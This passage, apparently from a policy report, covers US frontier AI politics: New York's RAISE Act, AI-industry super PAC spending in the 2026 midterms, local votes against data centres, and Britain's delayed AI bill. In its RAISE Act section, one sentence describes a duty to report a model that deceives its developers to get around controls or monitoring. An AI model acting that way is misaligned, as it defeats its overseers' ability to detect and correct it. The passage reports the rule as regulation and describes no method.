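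The judges divided roughly by the party of the president who appointed them. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, were Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. With only four judges, the pattern could easily reflect different views of executive power rather than party.

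### Why the testing centre had an easier time

Lutnick could present the same tests as a service to industry and a defence against China, so the Trump administration could keep Biden's programme without appearing to endorse Biden's views on safety. Amodei tried a similar approach in January, telling the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and did not question its military expertise. But that argument covered only part of the dispute, because although better test results might eventually have answered his worry about unreliable weapons, no test could settle how far a government should watch its own citizens. That month he also published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which made the limits look like a political judgement as well as an engineering one.

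Framing is only part of the explanation, because the centre and Anthropic were in very different positions. The centre belongs to the executive branch, so its staff must use the language that the president orders. The administration also gave up very little by keeping it, since companies could decline its tests and it could not stop a release. Anthropic was an outside supplier that could refuse the government's terms, criticise them and sue. The centre's survival shows that technical work can outlast a change of party when the new leaders find it useful. A harder test would come if the centre's staff found a serious danger in a model that the White House wanted on the market.

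## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign money that followed it

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, went through much the same bargaining as California's. But its sponsor in the state Assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and groups with ties to the AI industry spent more than $20 million on his race. Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, had worked as a data scientist at the software company Palantir.

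### What the act requires

When Bores introduced the bill, he said AI companies needed to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The final law requires only the safety plan and the incident disclosures. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an early amendment removed the outside audits and the whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the texts, instead dates both cuts to the final changes. Bores's office thought state labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections.

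The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 still banned dangerous releases, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. If the sponsor and the legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one that amends it. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53. She complained in a memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

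Governor Hochul and Bores agreed on a text that follows SB 53 in most places. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agreed changes became law on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

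The deal removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers, defined by revenue as in SB 53, have much the same disclosure duties as in California.

New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers normally have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and help fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law. The office can require further reports without new legislation, and Cooley says no California agency was given that power.

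Most incidents that developers must report involve death or injury. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public will not see these reports, but the office will publish anonymised summaries from January 2028.

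In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Bores and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, described the signing as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms," though they had already given up the rule that would have constrained those firms most.

### Two networks with an arm for each party

Bores had entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, while Hochul was still considering the bill. Most of the AI money in that race came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up its rival, Public First, a few months later.

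| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national rulebook | Stronger safeguards, with no freeze on state laws unless federal ones are adequate |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
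| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Related nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each and that the Brockmans gave another $25 million. The Los Angeles Times puts the total from sources tied to Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the political groups.

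A super PAC has to disclose its donors, but its affiliated nonprofits do not. If a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the public record shows the nonprofit's name but not its donors. Public First had received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors by June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. But a gift that pays for lobbying can still free other donors' money for advertisements. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

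Both networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Supporting both parties helps an industry keep allies whichever one wins. Before the June primaries, the three candidates who had benefited most from Leading the Future were all Democrats, though several of its main donors also give heavily to Trump's side, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

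The split between the networks did not follow party lines either. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won in November.

Other technology companies concentrated on state politics. Meta set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state regulation of AI. Google and Meta together funded another super PAC for California's legislative races.

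### Why the advertisements left out AI

In December 2025 American Mission paid for an ad that called Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, a "Trump conservative". The ad did not mention AI, and its closest reference was a line about "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First's Republican arm supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah by quoting Trump on her loyalty. In Oregon, an ad from one of the AI-funded groups praised the Democrat Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma".

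In a Gallup poll from September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since an ad openly calling for lighter rules would probably have lost its candidate votes.

Public First held the more popular position, but many of its ads didn't mention AI either. Most likely, both networks wanted members of Congress who would listen to them later, and party loyalty is a safer way to win a primary than AI policy. In Utah, Maloy and her opponent, Phil Lyman, had both asked for more openness about a disputed data centre, so they differed little on AI in ways that ads could use. Public First said it chose Maloy because she had worked on the issue. Lyman suspected older connections, since Stewart, Public First's co-founder, had held Maloy's seat before her.

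These ads brought AI money into the party-political arena without raising the dispute over AI. An Oregon voter who saw the Hoyle ad would not have known it had anything to do with AI regulation.

### Bores loses and Wiener wins

The Bores race was the main exception. Leading the Future released its first ad against him in December, shortly before Hochul signed his bill. It argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Supporters of federal preemption were making the same argument in Congress.

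By June its ads had shifted to Bores's character. They pointed out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help him in 2022. One asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The question assumes that someone should be shaping AI safety, which is an odd premise for a group that wants light regulation. Public First's ads said that Bores had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be and wrote the RAISE Act to hold big technology companies accountable.

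Just before the 23 June primary, the two networks had spent more than $15 million on messages for and against him, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. The Los Angeles Times found that each side had spent more than $7.5 million. Later totals were higher. Sataua gives about $15 million from Public First and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future, while Sledge gives a combined $21.3 million.

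Smaller groups also spent money to support Bores. Dream NYC, whose two biggest donors work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, spent more than $1.7 million. A super PAC founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million. Total outside spending on the race was more than $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member. Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026), and still led by about four points after nearly all ballot scanners had reported (City & State, 2026).

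The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Lasher also had the support of most of the party establishment, including Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who endorsed him in February, Hochul, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores had strong union backing, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). The gap was only four points, so either the endorsements or the attack ads could have decided the race, but the AI networks spent far more for Bores than against him.

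Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, did better in his race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the November election regardless of party. Wiener took 41% in the June primary and Connie Chan, another Democrat, took about 29% (Rodríguez 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). Pelosi, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan.

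Connie Chan conceded California's District 11 race to Scott Wiener on 4 November. Wiener led 55% to 44% with a little over half of the vote counted, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026). Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch article.

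AI was only one part of Wiener's appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) describes him as known for his work on housing and transgender rights, and his victory statement mentioned AI briefly in a long list of priorities. In both cities the main opponent was another Democrat. Candidates campaigned partly on their records on frontier AI, but the parties were not competing over it.

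### What the money did

Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks. By late October, only about 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand. Estimates for the whole cycle differ. The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, according to Public First's own figures, more than $63 million for Public First.

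Win rates are a poor measure of what this money bought. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its largest bet on a competitive general election lost. American Mission and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

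The money may have most affected politicians who never appeared in an ad. Molly White, the independent researcher who runs Tech Influence Watch, said before the New York primary that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Deterrence is hard to observe because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced. Researchers could compare legislators who expect a hard primary in 2028 with those who are retiring. If the legislators expecting a hard primary have sponsored noticeably fewer AI bills since June 2026 than before, and the retiring ones have not, the threat is probably working.

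So far there is little sign of this. Illinois passed its frontier safety bill several months after the attacks on Bores began, and the state legislators' letter against a federal freeze came in the month of the primary. Supporting candidates hasn't reliably won their loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Still, an industry needs fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one, so votes in the next Congress will be a better test.

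The attacks may also have helped Bores. WUWM judged shortly before the vote that the ads, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. He finished ahead of better-known candidates, including John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg. Polls that asked voters whether they had heard of him could test this, especially polls from weeks when only one side was advertising, because publicity from his opponents was hard to separate from publicity from his supporters once both networks were on the air.

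A third possibility is that the money drew attention to a subject Leading the Future preferred to keep out of its ads. The evidence is strongest among activists and donors. NDTV Profit reports that the Bores race mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from the group in October. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

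The money had become something to campaign against. Guardrails Alliance, a group that says it will oppose candidates whom the AI industry supports, spent over $1 million against two candidates who lost, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana.

AI would probably have become a campaign issue even without the super PACs, because disputes over data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks were already worrying voters. Researchers could test this by comparing when candidates began to mention AI in their own ads in districts with super PAC money and in similar districts without it. If mentions rose equally in both, the money did not put AI on the agenda.

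Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had retreated from the general election because they realised how unpopular AI was. According to UA.News, Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence their approach to AI policy. Budgets drawn up before the New York primary would help to settle this by showing whether Leading the Future had always planned to spend so little in the autumn.

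### Groups that took a party's side

Leading the Future's support for both parties annoyed the White House, NBC News reported in October 2025. In March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched Innovation Council Action, a group more clearly loyal to Trump, with plans to spend more than $100 million. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed it. Budowich said the group would back policymakers "who stand with the president" and hold the others accountable, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. The group also ranked legislators by how closely they followed Trump's AI agenda, which signaled the party's position to Republicans and implied that money could be spent against those who departed from it.

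The threat was slow to materialise. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group, whose YouTube video had 15 views. As a nonprofit, the group could keep its donors and much of its budget private, but it would have had to report any federal campaign ads it bought.

On the Democratic side, Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy launched the super PAC Tomorrow Together in September 2026. It planned to spend $4 million attacking four vulnerable House Republicans for siding with the AI industry (Raw Story, *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'*, 2026). It then added $2.5 million in ads against Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026).

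That was much less than the two main networks spent, and it had a different purpose. Public First would support a Republican who favoured safeguards, whereas Tomorrow Together wanted voters to associate the AI industry with Republicans. Flaherty said voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. After the election, Tomorrow Together announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, according to Riccardi in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

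At the same conference in Denver, the Democratic data analyst David Shor described AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation. This makes the Democrats' advantage less secure than Flaherty suggests, because a Republican can also support regulation without losing the party's voters. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor and a likely presidential candidate, has already distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry.

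## Data centres on the ballot in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI, but candidates in both parties attacked data centres. A data centre is a warehouse full of computers with its own power and cooling equipment, and companies have been building very large ones to train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of them.

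### Why a building is easier to judge than a model

To build a data centre, a company needs planning approval, a grid connection and often a tax break. Residents can contest each of these by attending a hearing or voting out an official, whereas a company can train a model without the town's permission. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that data centres became an outlet for wider worries about AI partly because people can oppose a permit but can hardly stop a company from releasing a product.

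People who lived nowhere near a data centre joined the dispute because of their electricity bills. When a utility builds lines and power stations for a large new customer, it asks a state regulator to let it recover the cost through its rates. If the regulator spreads the cost across all customers, households pay part of it.

Democrats won Georgia's elections for utility regulators in November 2025. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, saw the role of data centres in those races and in the Virginia and New Jersey governors' races as an early sign of a midterm issue. Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, opposed rate increases of 13% and 14% that she blamed at least partly on data centres, according to MundoNow's *Data Centers Become Major Issue in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

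Voters can judge much of the dispute over data centres from experience. They know what they paid for power last year and whether they want a large industrial building near their homes. To judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would have to rely on tests they cannot run and experts who disagree.

Fuel prices and ageing power lines also raise electricity bills, so it takes specialists to work out a data centre's share. But residents can oppose a rezoning without knowing that share. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a poll in which the effect on community life mattered more to many Americans than power prices.

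### Piqua votes out its commissioners

In November 2025, commissioners in Piqua, a small city in south-west Ohio, used an emergency vote to approve a data centre without the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). A non-disclosure agreement at first hid the name of the company behind it, according to WHIO-TV. The company was Meta, and the $1 billion project was planned for 600 acres of city-owned land.

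The city promised 100 full-time jobs. Mayor Jim Vetter called the project "the best economic development Piqua has seen in 40 years" (WHIO-TV, *Voters approve recall of 3 Piqua city commissioners*, 2026). A residents' group, Save Piqua, collected signatures to remove Vetter and two other commissioners. It also sought to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. One member said as many Democrats as Republicans were signing (WHIO-TV, *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls*, 2026).

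The ban passed with 67% of the vote, and more than 70% voted to recall the three commissioners. One voter complained that the project felt like it "was done sneakily", according to WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). Residents also objected to the water and electricity it would use, but none of the reported arguments concerned what Meta's models could do.

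After the vote, the city said it was unclear whether the ban affected Meta's project, which was already under way. Piqua will vote on another charter amendment about data centres on 2 February 2027, according to WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026). So far, the campaign has unseated three commissioners but has not stopped the data centre.

### From Ohio's zoning boards to its Senate race

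Local disputes like Piqua's spread through Ohio over about three years. In Wood County, one resident came to an early hearing on a data centre tax break. About two and a half years later, some 150 people packed the same room to question the county planning commission, as McLaughlin reported for BG Independent News. One called the commission "our firewall", but state law gives it little authority over zoning changes.

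Residents who failed to persuade local boards sought more favourable venues, with mixed success. In Wilmington, they forced a public vote on the council's decision to rezone 545 acres next to a proposed Amazon site. They also petitioned for stricter rules, but the Ohio Supreme Court kept that proposal off the ballot because one clause exceeded the city's powers.

The statewide group Conserve Ohio wanted a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, organisers needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July 2026 and are now aiming for the 2027 ballot. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that nine communities passed local measures modelled on the amendment.

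Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, suspended new tax exemptions for data centres while a legislative committee studied them. The two candidates to succeed him then took similar positions. Amy Acton, the Democrat, called for a conditional moratorium. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, promised that on his first day he would halt new approvals until a law required data centres to give their neighbours free electricity.

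The parties differed more in the US Senate race. Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, had championed data centres as lieutenant governor, and his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements calling him the "face of data centers". Husted had since introduced a bill to protect households from higher power rates, but he aired no advertisements on the subject.

In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which helps elect Republican senators, warned technology companies that Husted could lose his seat over data centres, and he later lost it to Brown. TechRadar's *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (2026) reports that the committee told the companies to "fix how Ohioans see" data centres.

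### What the 41 measures did

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for large developments. Other trackers counted 45 or 47 measures but found a similar pattern.

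Ohio had 21 of the successful measures, according to the Cato Institute (2026), so one state accounts for much of the national total. The 21 came from 18 communities, because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land.

"Data centre ban" describes only some of the measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the Ohio results, which include these:

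| Community | What voters decided | Vote against development |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | Ban all data centres | 76% |
| Urbana | Ban those above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Perry | Make developers who seek tax incentives post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% |
| Grove City | Require a citywide vote on very large developments | 54.6% |
| Sprigg | Set up a zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% |

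A Kansas community imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some other measures lasted only 180 days. State law often protects already approved projects, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains, so many of the new limits will mainly affect later proposals.

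Bans can also be expensive to defend. A developer sued Urbana in June over earlier restrictions, and the city could owe more than $100 million if it loses. The developer has offered instead to pay the city $50 million if it is allowed to build.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which need organised opponents, so these communities were not a random sample. But national opinion had also moved against data centres. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found that 44% of Americans favoured building them and 42% were against. By the summer of 2026, 61% opposed new ones in their own area and 14% supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The two results are not directly comparable, because people may support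 building data centres but not in their own area.

### Both parties ran against data centres

From January to August, supporters of Republican candidates spent over $22 million on advertisements that mentioned data centres, and supporters of Democrats spent over $21 million, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), which covered House, Senate and governors' races. Much of the early Republican spending was aimed at another Republican. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where most of the advertisements in the governor's race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the Republican runoff in June.

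Democrats pulled far ahead in spending on data-centre advertisements during the general election. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that they had spent $140 million by the end of October, compared with $28 million by Republicans. In Ohio, Democrats had spent nearly $28 million and Republicans nothing. The firm that tracked the spending could not find any advertisement that made an openly positive case for data centres.

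Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) found a similar pattern online. From late July to late October, 72% of candidates' advertisements on the subject promoted Democrats and 15% promoted Republicans. But Republican candidates who mentioned data centres were about as critical as Democrats. In January, supportive political advertisements had slightly outnumbered critical ones on the two platforms.

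A few campaigns accounted for much of the Democrats' lead. Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Governor Josh Shapiro's re-election committee in Pennsylvania made up 42% of the spending that another firm had tracked by early October. Shapiro had declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025, and his Republican opponent accused him of being too kind to technology firms. He later issued an order restricting data centres, and he won another term.

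In Texas the roles were reversed, with the Democratic candidate for governor, Gina Hinojosa, attacking the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, over data centres. In August Abbott made Texas the second state, after New York, to pause their construction, according to Desjardins and Anderson in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Hinojosa called the pause a "political ploy" and later defeated him. In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds also won. He opposed a year-long moratorium, but his advertisements promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates".

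President Trump continued to defend data centres. He told an Ohio rally that they would bring in money and that if the state shut them down, "They'll go to China." Many Republican candidates ignored this clear party cue from their president.

The parties competed over who would be tougher on data centres. Democrats could point to Trump, and to Republicans like Husted who had recruited the industry, while Republicans could point to Democrats like Shapiro who had also recruited it. Voters in many races had no candidate who openly wanted more data centres, so the results do not measure how many would have supported one.

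### How AI could score both 23% and 1%

Poll results from around the election seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. In CNN's voter poll, 23% called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% "a major factor". Mills reports that a week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked what drove people's votes.

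Voters in CNN's poll could call any number of issues crucial, whereas Cygnal's figure is the share of people who put AI ahead of every other issue. In CNN's poll, 23% called AI crucial. More than half said the same of government corruption, and slightly fewer said it of the cost of living, according to *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026).

Suppose that 23 out of 100 voters call AI crucial, but 22 of them care even more about prices or corruption. If each voter can name only one issue, just one will name AI, although all 23 still consider it crucial.

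When respondents can choose only one issue, concern about AI can also be counted under another. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may well choose the cost of living.

Other pollsters found much the same as Cygnal when they asked voters for one issue, so Cygnal's Republican ties do not explain its low figure. The Cato Institute cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% chose AI and data centres. When CNN asked voters in October for their main concern, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported that, apart from the economy, only corruption and the state of democracy passed 10%. Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reports that the pollster J.L. Partners found no issue above 9% except the economy and cost of living.

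Rating questions also produced high figures in other polls. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, though this placed it only 11th out of 16 issues.

| Poll | Type of question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CNN voter poll, November | Rate its importance | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
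| Pew, October | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% very important |
| CNN, October | Choose one issue | Not above 10% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Choose one issue | Under 1% |
| J.L. Partners, election day | Choose one issue | Not above 9% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Choose one issue | 1% |

A local ballot measure is like a survey question in which people rate a single issue. Voters in Piqua could reject data centres without giving up anything else they wanted. A vote for Congress combines every issue into one choice, so someone may vote for a data centre ban and then choose a senator because of grocery prices.

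Voters who called AI crucial backed Democrats by 66% to 31%, a much bigger lead than the party's 13 points among all voters in the J.L. Partners poll. This does not show that AI won Democrats those votes. In 2026, on 12 of the 16 issues in Pew's survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the issue very important. A loyal Democrat who considered most issues crucial would be counted in the 66% even if AI had no effect on their vote.

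Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats had a popular position, but 43% of voters in CNN's poll trusted neither party on AI.

Polls of people who voted would also miss anyone who stayed at home because of data centres. J.L. Partners attributed about 70% of the Democratic surge to turnout. It found that 35% of Trump's 2024 voters did not vote in the midterms, compared with 22% of Kamala Harris's. There is no good evidence on whether data centres kept any of them away. Inflation and Trump's unpopularity are more likely explanations, because far more voters named the economy as their main concern and most disapproved of his presidency.

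### Does the opposition extend to frontier models?

Growing opposition to data centres does not appear to have increased demand for AI regulation. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds, and expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly.

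Among people who never used AI, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But opposition to local data centres was almost the same in the two groups, at 64% and 60%.

This is the best evidence that the disputes are separate, but the second survey ended in July, before most of the advertising. Demand for regulation also started high, so it had less room to grow.

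There is some evidence that people who view AI negatively often oppose data centres too, although one view can spread without the other. In the exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies.

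Some Democrats tried to connect the issues. Tomorrow Together ran advertisements criticising four House Republicans for voting for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Curi (2026) reports in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* that the group's polls in their districts had found voters more concerned about the blocking of state AI rules than about data centres. Because the group wanted to campaign on AI, its polls are weaker evidence than Annenberg's. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed went further and called for a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence.

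The local measures do not regulate models. If Piqua's ban stopped Meta from building there, the company could train the same model in another town and release it without extra testing. Developers could also address some objections by paying for infrastructure. In Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), 86% of voters supported laws that would make AI data centres pay for their own grid connections and upgrades. A company could pay these costs without publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident.

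A national ban on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for after the election, would affect frontier AI more directly. Training the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, so a ban could slow their development. But it would slow developers regardless of how careful they are, and some might build their data centres abroad.

For now, opposition to data centres is mostly a separate dispute from the one over frontier models. It could help supporters of frontier rules, because it has shown politicians in both parties that they can criticise AI companies and win. That may make them less afraid of the industry's money when a safety bill comes up. But the opposition gives them little guidance on what the bill should require, since a voter who wants cheaper electricity may have no view on whether an outside auditor should test a model before release.

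## Britain, the European Union and the record of 33 parliaments

Labour won power in Britain in July 2024 with a manifesto promise to regulate frontier AI, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. The obstacles that slowed legislation in the United States don't explain the delay, because Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons, and Britain had no state AI laws to override and no super PACs.

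### A promise without a bill

Britain's Conservative government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It also set up a testing institute, which, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, it presented as a response to the risk of "serious, even catastrophic harm". Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that that autumn's meetings produced mainly voluntary commitments and institutes with few powers, which fell far short of the rhetoric about a turning point in history. They also think that talk of testing models before release crowded out the question of who controls the technology.

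At the 2024 election the two largest parties differed on AI legislation. Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* notes that the Conservative manifesto proposed no new law on AI safety, though both parties would have banned sexual deepfakes. *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a comparison of the manifestos on the political science blog The Loop, identified the Conservatives as the choice for voters who wanted freer innovation. It rated the Greens and Liberal Democrats best on ethics and inclusion, and the Greens best on AI's environmental impact.

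Labour first planned a narrow bill on large language models, then delayed it for at least a year to write a broader one that would also deal with copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. This was the reverse of subsystem shopping, because it tied frontier safety to a field where resistance was already strong. Copyright and AI had dominated the final exchanges between the two Houses over an earlier data bill, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes.

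The broader bill did not appear either. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, listed 37 bills. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, none would regulate AI, though one would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test new products.

People in and around the Labour Party give different explanations for the delay. The LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes the delay to "competing priorities". Hansen, on the party's left, argues in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* that Labour abandoned the pledge in favour of a light-touch policy that suited American technology companies. Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, has said that ministers want to stay aligned with Washington partly because the testing institute has special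 access to American models.

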